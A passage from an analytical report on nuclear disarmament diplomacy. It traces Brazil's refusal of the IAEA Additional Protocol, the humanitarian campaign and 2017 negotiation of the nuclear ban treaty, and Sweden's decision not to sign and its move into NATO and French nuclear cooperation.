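The argument about reciprocity is somewhat convincing in 2026, when China is building up its forces and Russia is at war, but much less so for the early 2000s. The United States left the ABM Treaty and disowned some of the steps when it was far stronger than any rival, relations with Russia were fairly good and China's arsenal was small. If governments drop these promises both when they feel secure and when they feel threatened, insecurity cannot fully explain why they do so.

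The coalition calls the claim that disarmament must wait for better security "unconvincing" and at odds with history. Chatham House offers a partial example from 1985, when the two superpowers had arsenals close to their Cold War peak but worked together to get an agreed document at the Review Conference. Two years later they signed a treaty eliminating their land-based intermediate-range missiles, though mostly for their own reasons.

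### Protest, and Brazil's refusal

The renouncing states mostly protested against the broken promises. They introduced UN resolutions, submitted working papers and reminded each conference of what the last one had agreed. Ireland (2026) told the latest conference that the promise of Article VI was "in retreat". These protests kept the texts of 1995, 2000 and 2010 in use as a standard but gave the five nuclear powers little reason to meet it.

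Brazil went further and withheld something the nuclear powers wanted. It has never signed the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that the agency introduced in 1997 after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from its inspectors. A state that accepts the protocol has to give the agency more information and let inspectors visit places it has not declared as nuclear sites. The United States and its allies have long wanted to make the protocol standard, but Brazil's National Defence Strategy of December 2008 states that the country will accept no additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers have made progress on their own disarmament.

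This let Brazil bargain without breaking its promise under the treaty. It continued to accept ordinary inspections and refused only the extra ones.

But Brazil also had other reasons to refuse. It wanted to protect its centrifuge technology, and in 2004 it argued with the IAEA over how much of the equipment inspectors could see at its Resende enrichment plant. Its navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, whose fuel is awkward to inspect. It also already has a joint inspection agency with Argentina. These reasons might well have kept Brazil out of the protocol even if disarmament had gone smoothly.

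There is no sign that any of them tried. Brazil's refusal to join the protocol won it more freedom from inspection, but no disarmament. The 2010 Review Conference described joining as each state's sovereign decision. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules on selling enrichment technology, but worded them so that a regional arrangement like Brazil and Argentina's could substitute for the protocol.

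A refusal by the whole coalition would have carried more weight, but South Africa, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand all accepted the protocol. Only Egypt also stayed out, and it cites Israel as the reason. Those that joined had good reason to, because stricter inspections make it harder for other countries to build a bomb in secret. As in 1995, the non-nuclear states could pressure the five only by weakening rules that protected their own security.

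Several coalition members therefore looked for a forum where the five could not delete their proposals. The 2010 document had expressed "deep concern" about the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons, and within three years governments were holding conferences on that subject outside the NPT.

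## From humanitarian conferences to the ban treaty, 2010 to 2017

Until 2010 the non-nuclear states mostly asked the nuclear powers for promises, and protested when the powers broke them. Over the next seven years, a large majority of these states wrote a treaty banning nuclear weapons, without waiting for any nuclear-armed state to agree. The nuclear powers could not block the treaty, but it does not bind them, because a treaty binds only the states that join it.

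The plan grew out of a series of lunches in 2009 and 2010. According to Ritchie and Egeland (2018), in *The Diplomacy of Resistance*, the people who met there had worked together on the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, bombs that scatter smaller bombs over a wide area. They doubted that a better technical proposal or a cleverer bargain would advance disarmament while governments still saw nuclear weapons as legitimate, or even prestigious. They wanted to stigmatise the weapons, which means making it a disgrace to possess them, so that having them would damage a state's reputation. Many supporters did not mind that the nuclear powers would refuse to sign a ban, because its purpose was to put on record that everyone else rejected the weapons.

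Most of the detailed accounts of this campaign come from its supporters. In *A contestation of nuclear ontologies*, Ritchie (2022) discloses that he worked with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) from 2013 to 2018 in support of the treaty. Elayne Whyte, the Costa Rican diplomat who presided over the negotiations, has also written about the campaign.

### The humanitarian conferences

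Austria, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland pressed the 2010 Review Conference to mention the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers accepted the phrase, probably because it required no action. Supporters of a ban could then point out that every NPT member had already agreed on the main reason for it.

In May 2012 Switzerland read out a statement on behalf of 16 states, saying that nobody should ever use nuclear weapons again "under any circumstances". That phrase rules out retaliation too, so it is hard to reconcile with deterrence. The 16 included South Africa, Mexico, Ireland, New Zealand and Egypt, as well as two NATO members, Norway and Denmark. Brazil was not among them. Later versions of the statement attracted 34 states in October 2012, 125 in October 2013 and 155 in October 2014, according to *Negotiation of a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition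 Treaty* (Ritchie, Borrie and Caughley, 2017), which UNIDIR published a month after the treaty talks ended.

Norway held the first of three conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013. Mexico held the second in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria held the third in Vienna that December. Experts and aid organisations presented evidence on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, farming and the climate, and how an accident or mistake might cause one. The conferences' main finding was that no government or international body could cope with the emergency after even a single explosion.

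The hosts summarized the discussion themselves and did not ask delegates to negotiate a text, so states had nothing to veto. India and Pakistan attended all three conferences, while the United States and Britain attended only the one in Vienna. The other five nuclear-armed states attended none. Even so, Ritchie and Egeland report that the conferences drew more states than the NPT meetings of the same years.

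The humanitarian argument also allowed countries to press for disarmament without having given anything up themselves. In 1995 and 2000, the non-nuclear states had argued that they had kept their side of a bargain. In Oslo the Norwegian foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said that nuclear disarmament was "everybody's concern", because fallout and famine would not stop at borders. This argument suited Austria and Norway, which had no nuclear weapons to dismantle, and made South Africa's past disarmament less of an advantage.

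### How much was ICAN's doing

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of several hundred organisations in more than a hundred countries, was the first to campaign for a simple ban. ICAN and the Non-Aligned Movement had earlier preferred a Nuclear Weapons Convention, a much longer treaty that would also organise the dismantling of arsenals. Ritchie and Egeland consider the shift to a ban an important step because the non-nuclear states could complete one by themselves.

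But ICAN owed much of its position to governments. In 2012 it was still fairly small. Norway paid for help in setting up and running its Geneva office, and made ICAN the official partner for campaigners at the Oslo conference. Norwegian money also supported research at UNIDIR and at a policy institute in Oslo. Ritchie and Egeland add that the network typically excluded campaigners who were sceptical of a ban, which helps explain why it presented a united position.

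ICAN then worked to build the diplomats' confidence. Its director, Beatrice Fihn, called the campaign a "battle for power" and quoted Martin Luther King. In January 2017, ICAN promoted the ban on Twitter with pictures of Princess Leia from *Star Wars*. Some diplomats adopted the same tone. A Jamaican delegate said the humanitarian approach had shown that the non-nuclear states "have agency". ICAN seems to have done the most to settle what the campaign should ask for and to keep its supporters together, but only governments could turn the idea into a treaty.

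### The New Agenda Coalition's four options

In April 2014 Ireland submitted a paper, *Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, to an NPT preparatory meeting on behalf of the six remaining members of the New Agenda Coalition. Article VI calls for "effective measures" towards disarmament, and the paper set out what these might be.

The coalition began by comparing how the NPT's members had carried out its two main promises. To stop the spread of nuclear weapons, they had inspectors, procedures for suspected violations and, in serious cases, the Security Council. They had built nothing comparable for disarmament, so it had come to look like "a voluntary endeavour" that the nuclear powers could undertake at their own pace. The coalition also argued that because the NPT was originally meant to last only 25 years, its negotiators in the 1960s must have expected either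 disarmament within that time or an agreed timetable. This argument is not very convincing, because they had deliberately kept deadlines out of the text.

The paper described four possible legal routes:

- **A comprehensive convention.** It would ban the weapons and organise their elimination. Costa Rica and Malaysia had circulated a model with five phases, from taking weapons off alert to destroying the cores of the warheads, and a new agency to supervise them.
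- **A ban treaty.** This could be a short text containing only the prohibitions, with the details of dismantling and inspection left for later.
- **A framework.** Several linked agreements would surround the NPT, including the test-ban treaty and a treaty on fissile material.
- **A hybrid.** States could combine parts of the other three.

The coalition did not recommend any of the options, but the ban treaty was the only complete one that the non-nuclear states could finish alone. A convention would need the nuclear powers' cooperation, and the framework relied partly on two treaties that had been stalled since the 1990s. The coalition described the ban treaty as writing down prohibitions that the non-nuclear states had already accepted, and expected that some NPT members "may be disinclined to join".

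The paper also argued that if Article VI makes disarmament every member's responsibility, as the five nuclear powers said in their own defence, the non-nuclear states do not have to wait for them before starting negotiations.

The coalition still based its case on the NPT bargain. It wrote that the "vast majority of States" had chosen to forgo nuclear weapons in return for assurances of disarmament. It did not explicitly mention South Africa's bombs, and came closest when it said that the IAEA's governing bodies had been given a role in disarmament only for states that had already eliminated their weapons and joined the NPT.

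Campaigners soon took up the list. Reaching Critical Will's *New publication on banning nuclear weapons* introduces a paper that examined the first three options and argued for a ban. Before the 2015 Review Conference, the New Agenda Coalition (2015) asked for special sessions on the legal options and for follow-up in the General Assembly. The second request mattered more because the nuclear powers had no veto in the Assembly.

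### The Humanitarian Pledge

At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria promised to work to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons, but none banned nuclear weapons everywhere. Alexander Kmentt, Austria's disarmament ambassador, writes that the promise was at first strictly a national commitment. Austria therefore did not have to negotiate the wording, and other governments could sign up if they liked it. By August 2015, 114 states had done so, and Austria's promise had become the Humanitarian Pledge.

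The pledge did not mention a ban treaty, and this vagueness probably helped it collect signatures. Ritchie, Borrie and Caughley nevertheless describe it as a "thinly veiled call" for one. The five nuclear-weapon states and many of their allies replied that a ban was premature and that disarmament should go step by step, beginning with the long-stalled test-ban and fissile material treaties.

### From the working group to the mandate

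After the 2015 Review Conference failed, the ban's supporters moved to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations even if every nuclear-armed state objects. On 7 December 2015 the Assembly voted to set up a working group, open to all UN members, to discuss the legal measures that a world without nuclear weapons would need. UNIDIR's *Taking Forward Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament Negotiations* (2016) records that the group met in Geneva for 15 days between February and August 2016, chaired by the Thai ambassador, Thani Thongphakdi.

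The nuclear-armed states could now be outvoted if they attended, and all nine stayed away. The umbrella states attended and argued for "practical steps" instead of a ban. According to the Arms Control Association's *Group Seeks Nuclear Ban Negotiations* (2016), the group adopted its report on 19 August by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions. Ritchie, Borrie and Caughley count 19 abstentions. The report recommended that the Assembly convene a conference in 2017 to negotiate a ban, and noted that more than a hundred states supported this. Many of those states were absent from the final vote.

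In October, 123 states voted for the conference in the Assembly's First Committee. The full Assembly confirmed the decision on 23 December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions and 32 states not voting (UN General Assembly, *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations*, 2016). The record lists Albania, a NATO member, in favour, but Albania did not take part in the talks that followed.

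| Stage | Who led | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian wording, 2010 | Austria, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland | Consensus of the NPT's members |
| First joint statement, 2012 | Switzerland | 16 states |
| Conferences, 2013–2014 | Norway, Mexico, Austria | No vote |
| Humanitarian Pledge, 2014–2015 | Austria | 114 states by August 2015 |
| Working group, 2016 | Thailand, as chair | 68 to 22 |
| Negotiating mandate, 2016 | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa | 113 to 35 |

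Whyte (2023), in *The Power of the Powerless*, names the same six states as leaders of the whole process. Ritchie lists Austria, Mexico, Norway, South Africa and Switzerland. Of Whyte's six, only South Africa had given up an arsenal and only Brazil had given up a secret military programme. The others, including Austria, Ireland and Mexico, had neither to give up.

Four of the six belonged to the New Agenda Coalition. These four had long experience of working together, contacts in several blocs and a legal argument prepared two years earlier, and Austria contributed the pledge. South Africa did not stand out from the group, as it should have if dismantling its nuclear weapons had been the main source of influence.

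South Africa's delegation drew on another part of the country's past when it told the 2015 Review Conference that it was time to end what amounted to "nuclear apartheid". ICAN's Norwegian branch likewise invoked Nelson Mandela's struggle against minority rule. Ritchie and Egeland quote speeches by many of the governments involved, and none of those passages mentions the six bombs. South Africans could speak about apartheid as its victims, but the bombs were a more awkward subject because the apartheid government had built them.

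### The American paper to NATO

In October 2016, the week before the First Committee voted, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper on what a ban would mean for their defence. ICAN published the leaked text. In it, the United States warned that allies or partners that signed a ban could create legal obstacles to extended deterrence, the use of American nuclear weapons to protect other countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). Carnegie's analysts added that a ban could increase pressure on European countries to send back the American bombs they host, or to stop buying aircraft able to carry them. Ritchie and Egeland write that American officials told the allies to vote against negotiations.

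In public, Washington called the proposed treaty "polarizing and unverifiable" and said it might harm practical work on disarmament. ICAN's *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016) argues that the US paper shows Washington believed a ban would have a significant effect even if no nuclear-armed state joined. The two positions are compatible, because a treaty could cause trouble inside an alliance without removing a single warhead. The US paper is good evidence that American officials worried about their allies' cooperation. But the legal obstacles it described would arise only for allies that signed, so it does not show that a ban no allies signed would have much effect on the United States.

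The Dutch peace organisation PAX had tried to reassure NATO governments in *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016) that members of a ban could remain in military alliances and take part in ordinary operations. This was a fair answer to the claim that a ban would end alliances, but PAX also acknowledged that the negotiations might produce prohibitions on operations involving nuclear weapons, which was what worried Washington most.

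In October, every NATO member voted against negotiations except the Netherlands, which abstained. By contrast, 12 NATO members had abstained on the New Agenda Coalition's first resolution in 1998, despite heavy lobbying. Even Norway, which had started the humanitarian conferences, voted no. Its government had changed in late 2013, and the new one was much less interested in ICAN.

The American paper probably hardened some governments' opposition, but many umbrella states had already opposed a ban in the working group that August. The resolution was also harder for them to accept. In 1998 an ally could abstain on a list of modest steps and remain under American protection, but a ban on the weapons would have required it to give up that protection. By asking for more, the ban's supporters lost most of the sympathetic allies whose votes had worried Washington in 1998.

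### Negotiating without the nuclear powers

The conference met in New York from 27 to 31 March 2017 and again from 15 June to 7 July. Whyte presided. By her count, more than 130 delegations took part, along with over 200 representatives of campaign groups, universities and survivors of nuclear explosions. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The United States, Britain and France said the ban ignored "the requisite security considerations", according to George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment.

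The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend the ban treaty negotiations. Chatham House (2021) attributes its attendance partly to a motion that members of the Dutch parliament had proposed in April 2016. The other 28 allies did not attend, including those that had gone to the humanitarian conferences.

Whyte opened the talks without a draft because she wanted delegations to say what the treaty should achieve before they became attached to particular wording. She circulated a first draft on 22 May, a second on 27 June and a third on 3 July. She kept control of the text herself, which avoided the usual rival phrases in square brackets. In the last two weeks, Ireland, Chile and Thailand each ran informal talks on a group of articles. Small delegations complained that they could not attend several meetings at once.

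Most of the work on the treaty took about three weeks, and some experts called the result a "shotgun treaty", according to World Politics Review's *Why the New Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is So Polarizing*. The leading states wanted to move quickly because they feared losing their political opportunity. The boycott made this pace possible because no delegation taking part had an arsenal to protect. It also meant that no one there knew from current experience what inspecting and dismantling an arsenal would take.

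#### Threats and transit

The final text forbids members to "use or threaten to use" nuclear weapons, and so rejects nuclear deterrence. Delegates had disagreed about whether to ban threats as well as use. A separate clause on threats could look unnecessary because the UN Charter already restricts threats of force.

They also disagreed about transit, the passage of nuclear weapons through a member's waters or airspace. New Zealand had lost its American security guarantee over a similar question in the 1980s. A strict rule would be hard to enforce because a government cannot easily find out what a foreign warship is carrying. The adopted treaty bans "stationing, installation or deployment" on a member's territory and does not mention transit. A lawyer might still argue that allowing transit breaks the separate rule against assisting a banned activity.

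#### Safeguards

Article 3 requires members to keep the IAEA safeguards they have when they join. A member without any must accept the agency's standard agreement, which covers all its declared nuclear material. The treaty does not require the stricter Additional Protocol, though a member that already has it must keep it.

Critics who wanted a ban to strengthen inspection can fairly object that the treaty does not require the Additional Protocol. But making it compulsory would probably have driven away Brazil, one of the six leading states, which refuses the protocol. The treaty is stricter with former nuclear powers than with Brazil. Under Article 4, they must give credible assurance that they have no undeclared nuclear material.

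#### The link to the NPT

Opponents feared that the ban would distract governments from the NPT or give dissatisfied members a rival treaty. Supporters replied that they were doing what Article VI required. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* (2025) likewise calls the ban a "good faith effort" to meet that duty.

Under Article 18, the ban treaty does not affect members' obligations under existing agreements, as long as those obligations "are consistent with the Treaty". If they conflict, the ban would prevail for its members. This is a problem for a country with nuclear duties in NATO, but much less so for an ordinary non-nuclear member of the NPT, which has already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. A state that left the NPT but stayed in the ban treaty would still have to forgo nuclear weapons and keep its safeguards. The ban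 therefore gives no state a legal route to a weapon, though it may well have made NPT meetings more bitter.

Delegates argued about withdrawal from the treaty until the last days. An earlier draft allowed members to leave at three months' notice, as the NPT does, while some states wanted no right to leave. They settled on 12 months' notice, and a member that is fighting a war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends.

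### What the treaty requires

Article 1 of the ban treaty forbids members to develop, test, make, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to have them on their territory (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Members also may not help or encourage anyone else to do these things. That clause makes membership especially hard for umbrella states, since it is difficult to rely on an ally's nuclear threat without encouraging it.

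Under Articles 6 and 7, a member must care for people under its jurisdiction who were harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, and take steps to clean up contaminated land. Other members that are able to help must do so, and a member that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a particular responsibility to help the countries it harmed. But no country that had tested them took part in the negotiations, so at the outset the main burden fell on the countries that had suffered the damage.

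The drafters also avoided several rules that the nuclear powers had used to block earlier treaties. Any 50 states could bring the ban into force by ratifying it, whereas the test-ban treaty cannot take effect until particular states ratify. Two thirds of the ban treaty's members can adopt an amendment, and no member has a veto. Members meet every two years, with a review conference after the first five years, and non-members may attend as observers.

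### Two ways for a nuclear-armed state to join

Article 4 lets a nuclear-armed state join either after it has destroyed its weapons or before.

A nuclear-armed state that destroys its weapons before joining the ban treaty must cooperate with an international authority that checks whether it has irreversibly ended its whole weapons programme, including the factories. It must start negotiating a safeguards agreement with the IAEA within 180 days of becoming a member, and the agreement must enter into force within 18 months of that same date.

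If a nuclear-armed state joins the treaty before destroying its weapons, it must immediately take them out of operation. Within 60 days it must submit a legally binding plan, with a timetable, for destroying them and closing or converting its nuclear weapons facilities. It then negotiates the plan with an international authority, and the other members must approve it. The treaty left the final deadline to be set at the first meeting of its members. A country that hosts another state's nuclear weapons can also join while they are still there, but must have them removed promptly.

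The treaty sets out its ban much more precisely than the process for eliminating the weapons, and it does not specify who the international authority will be. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* notes that the treaty has no verification system of its own, which supports the American complaint that it was "unverifiable". The gap is partly excusable, because inspections would have to suit a particular arsenal and no nuclear-armed state was present at the drafting. The New Agenda Coalition had suggested in 2014 that a short ban could leave such details to be agreed with the first nuclear-armed state to join.

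The option of disarming first matches what South Africa did, which left the IAEA to work out afterwards what the country had built and destroyed. Delegates added the option of joining before disarming in the second draft, on 27 June, which suggests that the first draft was closer to the South African example. But the resemblance does not prove that South African diplomats supplied the idea. Ireland ran the informal talks on these articles, and Whyte counts South Africa among the leading states but does not mention its bombs in her account.

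South Africa's history gave it no special position in the finished treaty either. Article 2 requires each new member to declare whether it ever had nuclear weapons and got rid of them. The extra checks in Article 4 apply only to states that had the weapons after 7 July 2017, so after making its declaration South Africa has the same rights and duties as members that never had them, such as Ireland.

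### The vote

Under the conference's rules, delegates had to do their best to reach consensus but could vote if they failed. On 7 July the Netherlands asked for a vote, and the treaty passed by 122 to one, with Singapore abstaining. At an NPT Review Conference, that one objection would have blocked the text. The Dutch voted no because they thought the treaty conflicted with their NATO commitments, according to *The Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2021), a briefing for the US Congress. Sweden voted in favour but later declined to sign.

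The United States, Britain and France rejected the treaty in a joint statement the same day. The treaty opened for signature on 20 September, and ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize in October.

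## Sweden's refusal to sign and the other renouncing states outside the ban treaty

Sweden voted for the ban treaty in July 2017, and its foreign minister hoped to sign it. Two years later she announced that Sweden would not sign. Sweden joined NATO in 2024, and in November 2026 its fighter jets exercised with the part of the French air force that carries nuclear weapons. Sweden had researched nuclear weapons, given up the option and then campaigned for disarmament for decades, so its change of course is good evidence of what can make a renouncing state stop pressing the nuclear powers.

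### Leaving the New Agenda Coalition

Sweden first distanced itself from other states pressing for disarmament in 2013, before there was a ban treaty. In the days before that April's NPT preparatory meeting, Sweden announced that it was leaving the New Agenda Coalition, according to The Local, a Swedish news site. At the meeting, about 80 states signed a South African statement on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. Sweden refused, although Norway and Denmark, both NATO members, signed.

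Carl Bildt, foreign minister in a centre-right government, phoned a radio programme to defend the refusal. He called the statement "a side issue that no serious countries were engaged in" and said Sweden did serious work elsewhere, for example on the test-ban treaty. A foreign affairs spokesman for the Liberals, one of the governing parties, worried that other countries would take less notice of Sweden.

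The government's reasons for leaving the coalition are less clear. A Swedish physicians' group that had lobbied it without success complained in Peace and Health Blog's *Carl Bildt* (2013) that the foreign ministry "prefers to align itself with the nuclear-weapon states". The group was hardly neutral, but Bildt's remarks support its view. The government probably left because of its own political outlook. Russia's annexation of Crimea and Washington's warnings about signing a ban both came later, so neither can explain the departure.

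### The yes vote and the American warning

The government of Social Democrats and Greens that took office in 2014, with Margot Wallström as foreign minister, supported the ban negotiations and took part in them. Sweden proposed some 20 amendments, including a definition of nuclear weapons and clearer limits on the ban on assistance, but the other delegations rejected most of them. Sweden voted for the treaty on 7 July 2017 but explained that parts of the text fell short of its wishes, according to a press release from the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs (2017).

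In late August the US defence secretary, James Mattis, wrote to his Swedish counterpart, Peter Hultqvist, and Swedish newspapers reported the letter's contents. According to Defense News' *Mattis reportedly threatens Swedish defense cooperation over nuclear treaty* (2017), Mattis warned that signing could endanger defence-industry cooperation between the two countries and would rule out joining NATO. Sweden's privileged partnership with NATO, known as the Gold Card, was also up for renewal that October. The industrial warning was serious because Sweden builds its own fighter, the Gripen, around an engine of American design.

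In public, a Pentagon spokesman said more mildly that the ban "could potentially affect our ability to cooperate with parties to the treaty" (Business Insider, *Mattis reportedly threatened Sweden with retaliation over signing a nuclear-weapons ban*). After the American ambassador to NATO repeated the warning, Wallström said on television in January 2018, "We do not care about threats" (Daily Sabah, *Sweden defies US, NATO threats over UN nuclear ban treaty*, 2018). Hultqvist, however, reportedly opposed signing.

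Wallström had already ordered an inquiry in October 2017. She wrote in a newspaper that she aimed to sign, but according to ICAN's *Swedish Foreign Minister wants to sign the ban*, she first wanted a review of the legal implications, especially for military cooperation with the United States. The inquiry therefore had to address Washington's objection as one of its main issues.

### What the Lundin inquiry concluded

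The government asked Lars-Erik Lundin, a former ambassador, to examine the consequences of joining the treaty. His January 2019 report, *Utredning av konsekvenserna av ett svenskt tillträde till konventionen*, advised that Sweden should neither sign nor join the treaty "in its present form".

His main argument was that joining would put Sweden's defence cooperation at risk. Sweden lies in an exposed position near Russia, had cut its forces after the Cold War, and needed to be able to receive military help. It had no formal guarantee of that help, so it relied on close cooperation with NATO, the United States and Finland. The treaty forbids members to encourage or assist nuclear deterrence, so Lundin thought joining would look like "a fundamental criticism" of the strategy of nearly all of Sweden's neighbours and partners. He expected them to hesitate to keep cooperating at the same level.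 NATO would still plan for the region, but with less regard for Swedish interests, and Sweden might not know about plans that affected its own territory. Joining would also rule out NATO membership for as long as NATO remained a nuclear alliance.

Lundin found the ban on assistance hard to apply because the treaty does not define assistance. Many components and much of the knowledge used in nuclear weapons also have civilian or conventional military uses. Swedish companies, researchers and officers posted abroad would need to know what the law allowed, and Sweden could not settle this alone because EU rules govern much of its export control. Foreign partners might avoid long contracts or joint exercises while the rules remained uncertain.

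He also thought the treaty set too low a standard for disarmament. It does not require members to belong to the NPT, ratify the test-ban treaty or accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which Sweden had promoted since the 1990s. Because a member cannot leave while it is fighting a war, a country that felt threatened might withdraw early, which could make a crisis worse.

Supporters had suggested that Sweden could join the treaty and improve it from inside. Lundin replied that members must encourage other states to join, so Sweden would be promoting a text that it was trying to change. He had also found no current or likely members willing to reconsider most of the Swedish amendments. Signing without ratifying would give Sweden no vote, and Swedish governments do not normally sign treaties they do not intend to ratify. He suggested that Sweden press for changes from outside and consider becoming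 an observer.

Lundin expected the treaty to put moral and political pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states and their allies, and those states to go "to great lengths" to limit its effect. If he was right, countries that depend on nuclear-armed states risk the most by stigmatising nuclear weapons.

### The critics' replies

Campaigners and scholars criticized the inquiry's methods. ICAN's *The Swedish TPNW inquiry* quotes Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, who said that a scientific journal would have rejected the report because of its poor records. Scholars from Swedish Pugwash, a disarmament group, complained that Lundin passed on the opinions of his many interviewees but said little about the reasons for them.

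This criticism matters most for his prediction that cooperation would suffer. Lundin based it partly on interviews with officials in NATO countries, who had reason to make signing sound harmful to Sweden. He accepted that NATO had a strong interest in working with Sweden because of its location, so the warnings may have been partly a bluff. But a Swedish government could find out only by signing, and if the warnings were genuine, Sweden would lose some of that cooperation.

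Greenpeace International (2020) objected that the report gave only cursory attention to the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and argued that signing would strengthen Sweden's role in disarmament. Lundin had used Sweden's national security strategy as his main standard, which left fairly little room for the humanitarian concerns that had led many states to want a ban.

The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Submission to the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs* argues that joining the nuclear ban would be consistent with Sweden's membership of the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. Lundin had discussed the biological weapons treaty, which Sweden joined in the 1970s with some hesitation because it had no effective means of verification. About a dozen countries are now suspected of breaking it. Supporters of the nuclear ban reply that the biological treaty still helped to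 establish an important norm. Lundin's objection about verification is weaker because Sweden had accepted the same defect before. But the Swedish government had expected the biological treaty to have no significant effect on Sweden's defence, which it could not expect of the nuclear ban.

Lundin's objection about the Additional Protocol is also weaker for Sweden than for the treaty as a whole. Sweden already has the protocol, and the ban treaty obliges members to keep their existing safeguards, so joining would not have loosened any Swedish commitment. Lundin worried that other countries would treat the ban as a new, lower standard, and he cited Brazil as one that already did.

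### Why Sweden did not sign

Wallström announced on 12 July 2019 that Sweden would not sign the treaty. According to the Associated Press (2019), she said that the treaty "in its current form is not ready", that it had no clear definition of nuclear weapons, and that parliament had no majority for signing it. Her government was also divided. She said Sweden would seek to observe the treaty's meetings. Her words "as it stands now", quoted in The Local's *Sweden declines to sign UN nuclear ban treaty* (2019), left open the possibility that Sweden would sign later.

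Swedish diplomats had raised the doubts about the text in New York before Mattis wrote his letter, so the doubts were genuine, but they do not explain the decision very well. Wallström's government had voted for the same text, and she then said she wanted to sign it. The missing definition also looks minor, since the NPT does not define nuclear weapons either and Sweden has belonged to it since 1970.

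A change in the threat from Russia explains little about Sweden's refusal to sign in 2019. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, three years before Sweden voted for the treaty. Fear of Russia made military cooperation more valuable to Sweden, but Sweden already had that fear when Wallström hoped to sign.

The lack of a parliamentary majority may have been enough by itself to keep Sweden out of the treaty, because a minority government could not have ratified it. But the argument within Swedish politics was largely about military cooperation, so Sweden's dependence on its Western partners is the best explanation. The American warnings probably had an effect because many Swedish politicians already feared losing that cooperation. Sweden might well have made the same decision without the letter, but it would have been much less likely to do so if it had not needed American and NATO help.

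### The Stockholm Initiative and NATO membership

A month before the announcement, Sweden had started a milder campaign. It brought ministers from 15 other non-nuclear states, including several umbrella states, to Stockholm to discuss how to revive disarmament under the NPT. The group became known as the Stockholm Initiative, and Sweden now chairs it with Germany. The group favours small "stepping stones" that the nuclear-weapon states might accept, and in their first statement the ministers called those states' engagement "essential for success".

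The Stockholm Initiative's recent proposals show how modest this approach is. Sweden's current foreign minister lists them in a written answer to parliament, *Svar på fråga 2025/26:679 av Laila Naraghi (S) Arbetet med Stockholmsinitiativet* (Malmer Stenergard, 2026). The initiative asks the nuclear-weapon states to discuss what prevents them from relying less on nuclear weapons, and calls for arms control talks to cover every type of nuclear weapon. Lundin had feared that Sweden would lose its role as a go-between if it joined the ban. Sweden kept that role, but the Review Conferences of 2022 and 2026 still failed.

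Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed Swedish policy much more sharply. Sweden applied to join NATO that May. It still observed the first meeting of the ban treaty's members in June. In the autumn, however, it voted against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, on which it had previously abstained. It did not attend the members' second meeting in 2023, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Sweden*. That September the foreign minister, Tobias Billström, wrote to ICAN that the treaty offered no "credible or effective path" to disarmament. Sweden joined NATO in March 2024.

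These events partly support Lundin, who had warned against giving up the NATO option. If Sweden had ratified the ban, it would have had to withdraw before joining NATO, and withdrawal takes 12 months. NATO's members took almost two years to admit Sweden, so there would probably have been time. But Sweden would have been applying to a nuclear alliance while still legally bound to reject nuclear deterrence, and any reluctant ally could have used this as a reason for delay.

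### Sweden and nuclear deterrence in 2026

As a NATO member, Sweden is under the alliance's nuclear protection, and during 2026 it also sought a closer relationship with France. In January the prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, revealed that Sweden was in very early talks with France and Britain about nuclear cooperation, amid doubts about America's long-term commitment to Europe (Breaking Defense's *Sweden eyes Franco-British nuclear weapons cooperation* (2026)). On 2 March President Emmanuel Macron offered European partners a part in what he called forward deterrence. The German broadcaster DW reports that this could include joint exercises, visits to French nuclear sites and temporary deployments of French nuclear-capable aircraft in other countries. Sweden and Denmark accepted the offer of talks in a joint statement.

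French and Swedish officials held their first "nuclear steering group" in Paris on 23 April (Swedish Prime Minister's Office, *Sweden and France held a meeting in the Nuclear Steering Group*, 2026). Four days later, the NPT Review Conference opened in New York. In October, Swedish Gripens took part in Steadfast Noon, NATO's annual nuclear exercise (Regeringskansliet, *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon*, 2026). From 16 to 18 November, Gripens flew over northern Sweden with French Rafale fighters and a tanker in the first joint exercise under the French scheme. The two defence ministries said the exercise involved no actual nuclear weapons and was not aimed at any country (Ruitenberg, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*, 2026). Kristersson presented a new government on 4 December.

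Sweden still calls for disarmament. Malmer Stenergard (2026) told parliament in *Svar på fråga 2025/26:787 av Håkan Svenneling (V)* that Sweden and its partners in the Stockholm Initiative had declared at the Review Conference that all existing NPT commitments still applied in full. Sweden has also taken a leading role in promoting the test-ban treaty from 2025 to 2027.

Sweden no longer criticises the nuclear powers evenly. When New START expired in February, Malmer Stenergard (2026), in *Svar på fråga 2025/26:505 av Håkan Svenneling (V)*, regretted that no limits remained, blamed Russia for suspending the treaty and China for expanding its arsenal, and credited the United States with trying to start talks. She did not mention Russia's offer to keep to the limits, whereas the New Agenda Coalition later asked both Russia and the United States to respect them. Sweden is also easier to dismiss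 now when it asks France to rely less on nuclear weapons, because France can point out that Sweden is helping to plan how French weapons might protect Sweden.

### Brazil and Egypt

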